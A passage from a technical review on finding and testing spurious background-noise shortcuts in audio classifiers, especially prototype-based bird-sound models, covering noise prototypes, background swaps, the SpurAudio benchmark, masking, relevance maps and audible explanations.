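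AudioProtoPNet has 48,670 prototypes, so even a careful reviewer would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the prototypes, or 487, are noise prototypes. A reviewer who recognises 90% of these would find 438. If the same reviewer mislabels 5% of the others as noise, that adds 2,409 false alarms, and only about 15% of the reported prototypes would be noise prototypes. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever noise prototypes are rare.

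Most users need only a small part of the model. An ecologist who monitors 50 species has 250 prototypes to check, and playing five clips for each takes 1 hour 45 minutes. A second person could then check every prototype the first person reported.

### From a match to a decision

A noise prototype affects the logit only if its weight is above zero, which anyone can check. In the earlier worked example, the noise prototype contributed 0.9 to the logit.

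Whether that changes a decision depends on the rest of the evidence. If an ecologist counts every score above 0.7 as a detection, the logit has to exceed 0.85, so removing the noise prototype changes the decision only for clips with logits between 0.85 and 1.75. A clip with a loud song and a logit of 3 remains a detection. The noise prototype matters most for clips of faint or partly hidden birds, which may be a large share of the clips from an unattended recorder.

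The worked example used three prototypes, but the model has five for each species, and some may be near-duplicates. In the car experiment, Baniecki and Biecek found almost interchangeable prototypes with partly conflicting weights. If two prototypes respond to the same hiss, removing only one would understate the effect of the noise.

### Noise that matches every clip

Suppose the noise prototype has a similarity of 0.60 to every clip, whether or not it contains a warbler. It then always adds 0.9 to the logit:

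z = −2 + 0.9 + (contributions of the other prototypes)

This is the same as having no noise prototype and a bias of −1.1. Every clip gets the same extra 0.9, so the ranking of the warbler clips stays the same. AUROC and cmAP depend only on that ranking, so removing the prototype wouldn't change them.

The scores would fall, however, and some detections would be lost, as in the worked example. This does not prove that the model relies on noise, because raising the bias by 0.9 would restore every score exactly. The extra 0.9 does raise the warbler's score relative to other species in the same clip, but so would a higher bias.

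Near-constant matches like this may be common. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of about 152 similarities in a clip, and nearly every outdoor recording contains at least one patch of background hiss. Either the bias or a constant prototype can set the general level of the scores, so little in training pushes the prototype's weight to zero. A sizeable weight alone is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

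The noise prototype is suspect if its similarity to the audio differs between clips with the species and clips without it. The table compares the two cases, again with a weight of 1.5 and invented similarities.

| | Similarity in warbler clips | Similarity in other clips | Contribution in warbler clips | Contribution in other clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise everywhere | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
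| More noise with warblers | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the second row, noise gives warbler clips an advantage of 0.6. Training would reward this because it separates the training clips correctly. If the clips without warblers had more noise instead, training would tend to push the noise prototype's weight towards zero, since the weights can't be negative.

Differences between sites matter too. If a noisy recorder produces a similarity of 0.80 in all its clips and a quiet one produces 0.40, every clip from the noisy site gets an extra 0.6. Even if warblers are equally common at both sites, an ecologist who uses one threshold for all recordings would count more of them at the noisy site. If most of the warbler's training recordings came from noisy places, this is probably a shortcut.

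These similarities are easy to compare because the model already calculates them for every clip. But a difference is only a reason to suspect that the model relies on noise. The noise prototype might respond partly to a faint warbler call outside the box, which would also raise its similarity in warbler clips. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the noise while leaving the bird sound unchanged.

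### When no prototype shows noise

A model can rely on noise even if all its prototypes look clean. The JPEG experiment produced such models, and the prototype (4, 3, 0) shows how this could happen with sound. Its closest clips would contain calls over traffic, and a reviewer would probably label it "call". Yet its similarity to traffic alone is 0.60, so with a weight of 2.5, a passing car adds 1.5 to the logit. If the clip contains no bird and nothing else in it matches, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.38.

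This is easy to miss because the display contains only the five closest clips, and a shortcut may work through weaker matches. A reviewer could also look at clips with moderate similarities, particularly clips that scored fairly high even though the species is absent.

The search might also leave out the recordings that contain the sound. Baniecki and Biecek showed that this can completely hide a problem. They trained PIP-Net to distinguish harmless from malignant skin lesions, then trained it further so that a small pattern in the corner of a photograph would reverse the diagnosis while barely changing the explanation. With a ConvNeXt backbone, the pattern changed 91.0% of diagnoses, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. Looking through the prototypes couldn't reveal the pattern, because none of the photographs illustrating them contained it.

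Unlike this deliberate sabotage, a spurious feature is present in the training data, so a search of all the training recordings would at least include it. A regional search like the one Heinrich and colleagues used might not.

### Explaining the original classifier

Many ecologists already have a conventional classifier and may want to use prototypes to find out whether it relies on noise. Heinrich and colleagues suggest this use because the prototype classifier and the conventional one share the same frozen backbone. But the prototypes show which embeddings matter to the prototype classifier's last layer, and the conventional classifier's last layer may have used different ones.

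One reason is that the original classifier averages the embeddings of all the patches, while the prototype version keeps only the best match. Suppose a half-second call fills two of the 152 patches and traffic fills the 19 patches along the bottom. In the average, the call has a value of 2/152, or 0.013, and the traffic 19/152, or 0.125. With equal weights, traffic would count more than nine times as much as the call. In the prototype version, both have a best match of 1, so they would count the same. The original could therefore have a serious traffic shortcut that is much weaker in the prototype version. However, training might have given the call a large enough weight to make up for the averaging.

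Conversely, a backbone may represent traffic even if the original last layer gives it no weight, or a negative weight that lowers the species' score. The new layer can't use negative weights, and one of its prototypes might come to represent traffic. That noise prototype would then be specific to the new classifier.

The test results confirm that the two classifiers make different decisions. On recordings from Hawaii, the classifier with prototypes had an AUROC of 0.87 and the one without had 0.72, a much larger gap than the average over all seven collections. If both had ranked the clips in the same order, their AUROCs would have been identical. Even identical rankings wouldn't prove that the classifiers used the same sounds, because a call and the traffic around it can produce the same ranking if they always occur together.

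None of this matters to someone who uses AudioProtoPNet itself to detect birds, because the prototypes are part of the classifier that produces the scores. Someone who keeps the original classifier can use a noise prototype to choose which sound to test, but has to run the test on that classifier.

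## Testing reliance by changing the background

A noise prototype suggests which sound to test. Testing whether a model relies on that sound requires changing it while keeping the bird's call the same, then checking whether the score changes. For example, the two roadside classifiers from earlier, where k stands for the call and t for the traffic, both give a score of 0.95 to the recording of a bird calling beside the road.

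| Test | Score if z = −3 + k + 5t | Score if z = −3 + 6k |
|---|---|---|
| Play traffic with no bird | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Add traffic to a quiet clip of the bird | Rises from 0.12 to 0.95 | Stays at 0.95 |
| Add woodland sound to a roadside clip of the bird | Stays at 0.95 | Stays at 0.95 |

Tests that mix sounds together can only add the suspect sound, so they need clips that don't already contain it. Adding woodland sound to a clip with traffic noise doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the traffic, because the traffic is still there.

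### Background without the bird

A background-only test runs a trained classifier on recordings without the target sound. Researchers don't retrain the classifier for this test, whereas in the clinical speech studies they trained new classifiers on silence. If the background has no effect, the classifier's score for a species should be no higher on background from that species' recordings than on background from other species' recordings.

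In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran this test on photographs by covering each object with a strip of its surroundings. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs of nine classes still got 42% to 46% of these pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the covered area, since a classifier trained only on objects against black, with no real backgrounds to learn from, got about 23% right. Cutting a call out of a recording could similarly reveal the call's length, so using stretches between calls is safer.

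A classifier that does poorly on backgrounds alone may still use them when the object is visible. Xiao and colleagues tested one network, pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, that got only 11.9% right with the objects covered, so the backgrounds alone were of almost no use to it. With the objects visible, its accuracy still fell by 11.9 percentage points when the backgrounds no longer matched them.

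The opposite error can occur if the person preparing the clips missed a faint call in the "background". A second person should listen to a sample of the clips.

### Recognising individual birds

Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues used the stretches of recording between songs in *Automatic acoustic identification of individuals in multiple species* (2019; preprint 2018), which is about telling birds of the same species apart. They give the example of two birds, one with a territory near a river, that a classifier could tell apart by the sound of the water.

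The study covered 13 chiffchaffs, 10 tree pipits and 16 little owls. For each species, the researchers trained a classifier on clips of the birds singing or calling, then tested it on recordings from later days or years. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, rather than a neural network. They measured its performance by the ROC AUC described earlier, for which guessing gives 50%.

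Stowell and colleagues report in the preprint that the AUC on background sound alone was close to 70% for chiffchaffs recorded a day apart, after software had filtered out much of the steady noise. For pipits recorded weeks apart, it was at chance level. The researchers suggest that the interval between recordings may explain the difference, because a soundscape changes as plants grow and other species become more or less active. But the two sets of recordings also came from different places, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

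A score of 70% on background is hard to interpret without the score on song, which was above 85% for the same chiffchaffs. The classifier must therefore also have used something in the singing clips that the background lacked, most obviously the voice. When the researchers limited training to 15 clips per bird, the score on song fell to between 70% and 80%. Since the background score was near 70%, a song score in that range could come almost entirely from recognising territories.

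The two scores are more useful for comparing two versions of a classifier than for assessing one alone. In most cases, an improved version did much better on song but hardly any better on background, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the birds' voices. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't show how much of a classifier's performance comes from the voices, because the classifier may use the background less when a song is present.

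### Swapping the background

In a background swap, the tester adds background from another class to a recording and measures the change in output. Stowell and colleagues mixed each test song with background from another bird's recordings, which they compare to recording a bird outside its home range. The song and its original background both remain in the mix, unchanged.

Only the chiffchaffs recorded within one year showed a large drop in AUC, and this drop disappeared with the improved classifier, whose training had included mixed backgrounds. The effect of the swaps averaged over all three species was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), so the average alone would not have revealed the problem with chiffchaffs.

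When the test recordings came from a later year, swapping backgrounds made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence against reliance on the background than it seems, because if the added backgrounds also came from the later year, they may no longer have resembled those in the training data. A classifier that had learned the training backgrounds would then have had nothing to respond to. Swaps should therefore use backgrounds similar to those in training, but not the same recordings.

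AUC can also hide smaller effects, since it changes only when the clips' ranking by score changes. Stowell and colleagues therefore measured how far each score moved after the swap. The basic classifier's scores moved two to six times as far as the improved one's.

I think it is too quick to treat a large change in output as a sign that the classifier uses the background, because added noise also masks the song, and masking can lower the score of a classifier that has learned only the song. A better sign is a rise in the score of the bird whose background was added, since there is no obvious reason why masking alone would favour that bird.

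Xiao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in photographs, where cutting out an object leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. They pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, and separately onto one from a random class. One network's accuracy was 96.3% on the original pictures, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 20.7 points, but same-class backgrounds also lowered it by 6.4, so only the other 14.3 points are good evidence that the network relied on the background's class. In audio, the equivalent control is to add equally loud background from another recording of the same species.

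### What happens when backgrounds change in SpurAudio

SpurAudio, the benchmark that Abu Ayoub and colleagues released in May 2026, applies the idea to many kinds of sound. It contains 16,378 mixtures selected from 50,116. The targets belong to 38 classes, such as crows and chainsaws, and each class has four kinds of background. Annotators rated whether each background drowned out the target, was too quiet to notice or contained other unwanted sounds, and discarded mixtures with low ratings. The target and background differ by 8 decibels, which is close to the average difference measured in noisy everyday settings.

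The main tests use five labelled clips for each of five classes. The new clips have either the same kinds of background as the labelled clips of their class or backgrounds that may also occur with other classes. For example, if the labelled crow clips contain aeroplane noise and the labelled pig clips contain rain, a new crow clip might contain rain.

The table compares the Qwen2-Audio results mentioned earlier with those for three other large pretrained backbones. The main rule again assigns each clip to the class with the nearest average. The last two columns give the loss for a cosine-similarity classifier and for Proto-LP, which also uses similarities among the new clips.

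| Backbone | Class averages, same backgrounds | Class averages, changed backgrounds | Loss in points | Loss with cosine similarity | Loss with Proto-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 95.30% | 86.98% | 8.32 | 8.71 | 1.75 |
| AudioMAE | 93.05% | 80.02% | 13.03 | 12.24 | 2.40 |
| AST | 95.88% | 87.42% | 8.46 | 9.14 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.72% | 84.99% | 9.73 | 10.39 | 1.49 |

CLAP's error rate almost tripled, from 4.7% to 13.0%. Masking probably doesn't explain this, because the backgrounds were equally loud in both conditions.

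Tests by Abu Ayoub and colleagues on new clips with no background also support this. Accuracy was lower than with matching backgrounds but higher than with changed ones. If backgrounds only masked the targets, accuracy should have been highest without them, so matching backgrounds must have helped. Part of the difference between clips with matching backgrounds and those with none could have another cause, since the labelled clips also had backgrounds.

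The loss was larger when the background was louder and when there were more labelled clips. With CLAP and class averages, it rose from 3.83 points with one labelled clip per class to 8.32 with five. Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that extra examples can reinforce the link between a class and its backgrounds.

#### Embedding length and direction

Abu Ayoub and colleagues tested how background sound affects embeddings by comparing target sounds with and without it in 15 versions of a small network. They measured each embedding's length and its direction, the latter as its cosine similarity to the average embedding of the clean clips in its class.

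Background sound mostly made embeddings shorter. In the version trained with class averages, the mean length fell from 83.3 to 58.7, while the mean cosine similarity fell only from 0.938 to 0.928. The cosine similarity fell by no more than 0.025 in any of the 15 versions.

This matters because the squared distance between a clip's embedding q and a class average p depends on both length and direction:

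‖q − p‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖² − 2‖q‖‖p‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between q and p. If q and p point in the same direction but have lengths of 59 and 83, their cosine similarity is 1, yet they are 24 apart, which may be further than q is from the average of another class.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues conclude that methods that ignore an embedding's length, including cosine similarity, greatly reduce the accuracy lost when backgrounds change. Their results support this for Proto-LP but not for cosine similarity in general. In the small network, a cosine classifier lost 6.0 points, compared with 12.7 for an ordinary last layer, but it was less accurate both before the change and after it (59.2% against 63.1%). In a deeper network it lost slightly more than the ordinary layer, and it had no consistent advantage in the large models. The researchers themselves say that deeper networks mix background information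 into the embedding's direction.

The explanation is also incomplete because the measurements compare clips with and without background, whereas every clip in the main accuracy test has a background. Embedding length can explain the loss of accuracy in that test only if some backgrounds shorten embeddings more than others. A fall of 0.01 in cosine similarity may also be enough to change the label if another class is almost as close.

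AudioProtoPNet also uses cosine similarity, so background sound such as traffic affects its scores only if it changes an embedding's direction, not just its length.

### Matched clips with and without the suspect sound

Swapping a clip's background replaces all the background sound, so it may change more than the traffic noise. A roadside recording may also differ from a woodland one in its insects, echoes and recorder. A test of traffic noise alone should compare two versions of a clip that differ only in that noise.

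*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) describes an earlier method that changes one property of an image at a time, such as hue, texture or contrast, and tracks the image's similarity to each prototype. Applied to audio, the same method would show whether traffic noise changes similarity only to the noise prototype or also to the prototypes that seem to represent calls.

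Adding a recording of traffic to a quiet clip leaves the call itself unchanged but masks part of it. Filtering traffic out of a noisy clip avoids the masking, but may damage the call and leave an unnatural gap at low frequencies. A third option is to use two real clips from the same recorder, one from just before a car passes and one as it passes. These contain no mixing artefacts, but the bird may move or sing differently in the second clip.

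If the tester replaces the background completely, the choice of replacement can affect the result. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, puts cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise whose strength falls with frequency. Digital silence, the audio counterpart of a black background, may be just as unfamiliar to a model trained on outdoor recordings. A result that holds with silence, soft noise and real woodland sound is more convincing than one that depends on a single replacement.

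### Removing the prototype

In prototype removal, the tester leaves the recording unchanged, sets a prototype's weight in the model to zero, and measures the change in output. *Proto-lm* (2023) uses this kind of measure to check that a text classifier's prototypes influence its decisions.

Removing a prototype from AudioProtoPNet lowers the logit by that prototype's contribution, w(j)s(j), so the immediate effect can be calculated in advance. The calculation doesn't show which sound in the clip produced the similarity, s(j).

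Removal can also cost detections merely by lowering every score, as in the earlier case of noise that matches every clip. The remedy is to replace the prototype's contribution with its average over many clips instead of with zero. If s̄ is the average similarity, the new logit is

z′ = z − w(j)(s(j) − s̄)

A prototype with the same similarity to every clip then has no effect when removed. The replacement value also matters in other kinds of network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested whether a small part of a language model could do a task without the rest. The result depended on whether the researchers replaced the activity of the other parts with averages or with values from other inputs.

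A fall in accuracy after removing a prototype doesn't show that the prototype represented a shortcut. In a user study in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), participants requested the removal of about 81 prototypes each, on average, from image classifiers. Removing them lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, but after retraining the loss was 0.6 points. Most of the initial loss came from weights that no longer suited the remaining prototypes.

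Hiding part of the input can test whether a sound causes the match with a prototype. *This actually looks like that* applies this test to a model that detects drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. The researchers first hid everything except the patches that best matched the prototypes, and the model's decisions changed little. They then hid the patches that matched the disease prototypes as well, and the predicted probability of drusen fell by 0.42 on average. For a noise prototype, a tester could replace the noisy patch with quieter background from the same clip and check whether both the similarity to the prototype and the class score fall.

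### A test for a suspected traffic prototype

No published study appears to have run a background swap or matched-clip test on an audio model whose prototypes people can inspect. SpurAudio's prototypes are class averages, which can't be played as audio. The closest test of AudioProtoPNet is in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, which altered recordings to disturb the model's embeddings. One stability score averaged 0.38 over seven collections after ordinary training and 0.57 after one type of adversarial training. But these alterations were calculated to mislead the model, so the scores don't show how it would respond to ordinary traffic noise.

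The following protocol and its numbers are therefore invented. Suppose the clips closest to one of the roadside bird's five prototypes contain traffic noise, and that prototype has a weight of 1.5.

1. Collect 200 quiet clips in which the roadside bird calls and 200 quiet clips without it, from at least 40 places that are not in the training data. Have a second person check the clips for faint calls and distant cars. Quiet clips matter because the model keeps only the best match for each prototype, so adding a car to a clip that already contains one may change nothing.
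2. Make two altered versions of each clip, one with traffic and one with wind. Choose wind recordings that cover the call's frequencies about as much as the traffic does. Make both sounds 8 decibels quieter than the call, and use the same range of levels for the clips without the bird. Repeat the test with louder and softer noise.
3. Record the logits of the roadside bird and of 20 other species, as well as the similarity to each of the roadside bird's prototypes.
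4. Remove the suspected prototype, replace its contribution with the average, and run all the clips again.

The main quantity is the difference between the logits with traffic and with wind, calculated for each clip and then averaged. The results for the roadside bird might look like this:

| Clips | Unaltered | With wind | With traffic | Traffic minus wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird calling | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
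| No bird | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

Wind lowers the logit by 0.4 when the bird is calling, presumably by masking the call. Someone who compared the clips with traffic to only the unaltered ones would therefore find a rise of 0.4 and miss half of the effect.

The similarities show how much each prototype contributes to the difference. If the similarity to the suspected prototype is 0.40 higher with traffic than with wind, that prototype accounts for 1.5 × 0.40 = 0.6 of the difference. The remaining 0.2 or 0.3 must come from the other four prototypes, including any that sound like clean calls. Removing the suspected prototype should reduce the difference to exactly this remainder.

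| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Traffic raises the roadside bird's logit more than wind does, and removing the prototype eliminates most of the difference | The model relies on traffic, mainly through the suspected prototype |
| Traffic raises the logit more than wind does, but removing the prototype changes little | The model relies on traffic through its other prototypes |
| Traffic and wind both raise the logit by a similar amount | The model responds to noise in general |
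| Traffic raises the logits of all 21 species by a similar amount | The model responds to traffic, but not as a particular sign of the roadside bird |
| Traffic and wind have nearly the same effect, and neither raises the logit | There is no sign of reliance on traffic at the levels tested |

The tester should decide beforehand the largest difference that would count as negligible, such as 0.2. Clips from the same place are not independent, so the margin of error should reflect the number of places, not clips. A difference of 0.1 is good evidence against reliance on this kind of traffic if the margin of error is 0.05, but inconclusive if the margin is 0.6.

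A negative result is also only useful if the test can detect a shortcut. One way to check this is to train a second model on data where traffic is deliberately paired with the bird, much as Bolaños and colleagues did with wind, and run the same clips through it. If the test misses that planted shortcut, its negative result for the original model is weak evidence that the model ignores traffic. A positive result should be checked on unmixed audio, such as roadside recordings made when the bird is silent. If those clips don't score higher than similar clips without traffic, the mixing itself may have caused the effect.

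## Finding spurious sounds in models without prototypes

Most classifiers in use have no prototypes. Their users can still run background-only tests and background swaps, which need only recordings and scores, but they cannot use a noise prototype to choose which sound to test. Instead, they usually use post-hoc explanations to estimate which parts of a recording produced the score.

### Masking short segments

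The most direct method is to silence parts of a recording and see how the classifier's score changes. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) divide each recording into 100-millisecond segments. They make about 3,000 copies of the recording and replace 20% to 40% of the segments in each copy with silence or random noise, in blocks of up to half a second. They then run the classifier on every copy and record the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of the class it chose for the original recording. For a classifier with a sigmoid output, this is the logit z.

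A simpler model then learns to predict the log-odds from the list of masked segments. A random forest was the best choice, and a segment counts as important if the forest's predictions depend heavily on whether that segment was masked. These importance values have no sign, so a segment that lowers the log-odds can look as important as one that raises them.

The researchers checked the method on sounds whose timing they knew, such as the word "little" in read speech and bass drum hits in a drum sequence. They measured accuracy with the AUC, which here is the chance that a segment inside the target sound gets a higher importance than one outside it. The random forest beat two linear methods on every dataset, and all three came close to a perfect 1.0 for "little". Another popular check is to mask the most important segments and measure how far the classifier's score falls. On the drum sequences,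 one of the linear methods ranked first on this check despite having the lowest AUC, so a large fall in the score is poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

They also created a shortcut by adding a cough at a random point in every "happy" clip in a collection of emotional speech. The classifier's AUC for happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, so anyone who played the segments marked as important would probably have noticed the problem.

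In one example, the researchers took the same clip and explained the prediction of a classifier trained without coughs. The most important segment contained the word "great", but the cough had some importance too, probably because the training data contained few coughs. An unfamiliar sound can affect the output of a classifier that has learned no shortcut, so a peak in importance over a cough in one clip is weak evidence of a shortcut.

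This method works well for coughs because they are short. A traffic rumble that lasts the whole clip is harder to find, because masking 40% of the segments leaves plenty of rumble in the rest. If the classifier uses the best match anywhere in the clip, the rumble's effect hardly changes. If it averages over the clip, every segment of rumble matters about equally. Either way, the only peak may be at the bird's call, even if the classifier relies mostly on traffic.

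Other versions mask frequency bands, or use software to separate a recording into sources and mask one source at a time. Either could isolate a rumble, but the second works only for sources the software can separate.

### Relevance maps

A relevance map gives every point of a waveform or spectrogram a number for its contribution to the score. One common method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a silent input into the real recording and tracks the effect on the output:

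contribution of input i = (x(i) − x′(i)) × (average of ∂F/∂x(i) on the way from x′ to x)

Here x is the recording, x′ is silence, and ∂F/∂x(i) is how fast the output F changes with input i. For the roadside classifier z = −3 + k + 5t, the call input k contributes 1 and the traffic input t contributes 5. Together they account for the rise in z from −3 to 3.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Delzer and Bender describe, divides the output among the numbers in the last layer, then divides each share among the numbers in the layer before, and so on back to the input. A third method, Grad-CAM, weights each feature in the backbone's coarse grid by its effect on the class.

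Steady noise is easier to find on a relevance map over frequency than on one over time. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every spoken "zero" in a collection of digits. The resulting classifier labelled 98% of noisy clips as zero, whatever the digit. The map over time showed relevance throughout the clip, and the only sign of the shortcut was the relevance before and after the word. On the map over frequency, most of the relevance lay below 50 Hz, well below the pitch of a human voice.

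If a bird classifier relied on traffic noise, relevance might similarly appear along the bottom of the spectrogram. But these researchers knew about the noise and could compare the map with one from a classifier trained without it, which someone with only one classifier can't do.

Relevance maps are also imprecise. In *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) made ten-second mixtures of household sounds and checked whether relevance coincided with the labelled sound. Relevance peaked during that sound 82.6% of the time, compared with 28.3% for random maps. A network trained on the same labels but designed to score each moment separately reached 97.3%.

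The overlap between the marked and true times, divided by their combined length, averaged only 0.39. It was 0.32 for speech, although the classifier recognised speech better than any other sound. A map might therefore mark only a syllable or two of a recordist's announcement. The sounds tested were also at least 15 decibels louder than the background, which is rarely true of distant traffic in a recording of a bird.

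People can draw opposite conclusions from such maps. *Enhancing Sound Texture in CNN-Based Acoustic Scene Classification* (2019) used Grad-CAM on networks that recognise places, and concluded that they mostly use the general background texture. *A Two-Stage Approach to Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020) used a closely related method and concluded that such networks use distinct events, such as a bus braking or birds in a park. Both may be right, since the networks differed, but changing the sounds would be a better test. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) used maps to form hypotheses, then tested them by altering the recordings.

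#### An unplanned case in fake speech detection

Maps can reveal a cue that nobody planted. *Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection* (2021) reports that in one recording, a fake-speech detector relied mainly on the stretches without speech, which the researchers had not expected. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) supports the suspicion that detectors use silence as a cue. It reports that genuine recordings in a standard collection had longer silences at the start and end than fake ones, and that trimming these silences substantially changed detectors' error rates.

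*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors with similar performance on a newer dataset. The researchers used integrated gradients to find the most relevant regions of the audio, then labelled those regions by hand. One detector relied mainly on non-speech and environmental sounds, while the others relied more on individual speech sounds or word boundaries. Masking each detector's main cues reduced its performance.

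It is less clear whether these cues are spurious. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) averaged relevance maps over many clips and found that 7% to 25% of the relevance lay outside speech, depending on which system had generated the fakes. Some of this non-speech relevance may be legitimate, since speech generators don't always reproduce natural pauses. Extra silence at the start of a file is a worse clue, because anyone can trim it. The total for non-speech relevance doesn't distinguish unnatural pauses from this extra silence.

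### Explanations that people can hear

Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, turn an explanation into sound. Their method describes a spectrogram X as a sum of fixed frequency patterns that become louder and softer over time:

X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a pattern, such as the harmonics of a siren, and each row of H is one pattern's loudness over time. For a collection of 50 environmental sounds, the researchers first learned 100 patterns from the training clips. They then trained a small network, the interpreter, to produce H from the classifier's hidden layers. During training, WH has to resemble the original spectrogram, and a simple last layer has to predict the classifier's output from H.

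A pattern's contribution to a class is its loudness combined over time, multiplied by its weight for that class. Software creates the explanation by filtering the original recording to keep only the patterns with the largest contributions.

In one demonstration, Parekh and colleagues mixed the sounds of a barking dog and a crying baby. The classifier chose "dog", and the explanation contained the bark with only a faint trace of the baby. In another, they added white noise to a recording of a crowing rooster, at the same loudness as the crow, and the explanation contained almost none of the noise. They regard this as strong evidence that the classifier used the crow. The method can also help explain errors. When the classifier mistook a crying baby for a car horn, the explanation sounded like a car horn.

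These examples don't show that the method can find a shortcut, because nobody had trained the classifier to rely on the baby or the noise. A better test would use a classifier known to rely on noise and check whether the noise can be heard in the explanation.

The choice of patterns could even hide a shortcut. An ordinary dictionary for noisy New York street recordings contained many noise patterns, which made explanations harder to understand, so Parekh and colleagues learned ten noise patterns separately and left them out of the final dictionary. This didn't remove all the noise, but it makes explanations cleaner even if the classifier relies on noise. Someone looking for a traffic shortcut should therefore keep those patterns in.

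The user study in Listen to Interpret had a similar bias. Fifteen people rated how well each explanation matched the part of the recording associated with the predicted class, and they preferred Listen to Interpret to a masking method for music, dogs and alert signals. But an explanation that correctly revealed traffic behind a "dog" label would have got a low rating on this measure. Sound may still be the better medium for explanations, since people in the spoken-digit study mentioned earlier understood them better by ear.

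The interpreter also only approximates the classifier. On the environmental sounds, its top prediction matched the classifier's for 65.7% of clips. Removing the selected patterns lowered the classifier's probability by a median of 0.113 at the most inclusive setting, while removing the same number of other patterns had almost no effect. The selected patterns therefore mattered, but in many clips most of the evidence was outside them, or the classifier did not need them.

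*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) does not use a dictionary. It trains a network to mark part of the spectrogram so that the classifier is confident when it receives only that part and unsure when it receives the rest. On noisy environmental sounds, the classifier gave its original label to 42% of the marked parts, compared with 33% for Grad-CAM and at most 15% for Listen to Interpret. The comparison favours the new method, because its training objective is close to what this test measures, yet the classifier still gave most of the marked parts a different label.

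### Describing the important segments in words

Each of these explanations covers one decision, so a reviewer would have to go through many clips to notice a pattern. Bolaños and colleagues automated that work in their 2026 study of planted correlations, whose method has five steps:

1. Find the important 100-millisecond segments of a clip with masking and a random forest.
2. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
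3. Have six audio-language models, which take sound as input and reply in text, describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, give a language model the descriptions of 30 clips per class and ask for five concepts that recur in that class and not in the others.
5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six sets of descriptions produce it.

They tested the method on the classifiers described earlier, which they had trained with and without an accompanying sound such as wind. They used five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, and for each pair, the two training sets differed only in the clips of the target class. Each class had 500 clips, a tenth of them for testing.

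The table shows the classifiers trained with the accompanying sound. Recall is averaged as before, and the numbers in brackets show how many of the six models supported a concept.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
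| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |

The first four drops are statistically significant, and Bolaños and colleagues count them as learned shortcuts. The result for cars is convincing because a classifier trained without speech scored almost the same on both test sets (0.813 and 0.807), so the clips with speech weren't easier to classify.

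The method clearly named three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, wind, it found only "continuous sound", with the minimum support. One of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, produced "wind", and it was the only one to name the expected concept in all ten cases. But a developer wouldn't have known beforehand which model to trust. Someone who played the clips could probably have identified the wind.

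The wind case also most resembles a field recording of a bird. The wind may have been hard to name because it was steady, because it sounded behind the chirping in the same segments, or because the models describe wind poorly. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

None of the accompanying sounds appeared among the concepts for classifiers trained without them. This evidence is limited, because the clips used to explain those classifiers apparently didn't contain the sounds either. The clock is a better control because it was in the dog clips but the classifier hadn't learned to rely on it. No clock concept appeared, though the models may have missed the ticking.

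The researchers report no false alarms, but they count only the sounds they planted. For applause without laughter, the method also produced "crowd noise", "beep" and "explosion". They attribute "explosion" to a misheard burst of applause, and "beep" to music cut off by the masking. But 21 of the 30 clips did have crowd-related labels. The researchers suggest the method had found an unplanned shortcut, but they didn't test whether the classifier relied on crowd noise. A background swap would be one way to check.

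The rule that a concept must be unique to one class could exclude spurious sounds in collections of bird recordings. If the recordings of ten species all contain traffic, the language model may discard traffic as a shared sound, even if the classifier uses it for all ten.

### When nobody knows what to look for

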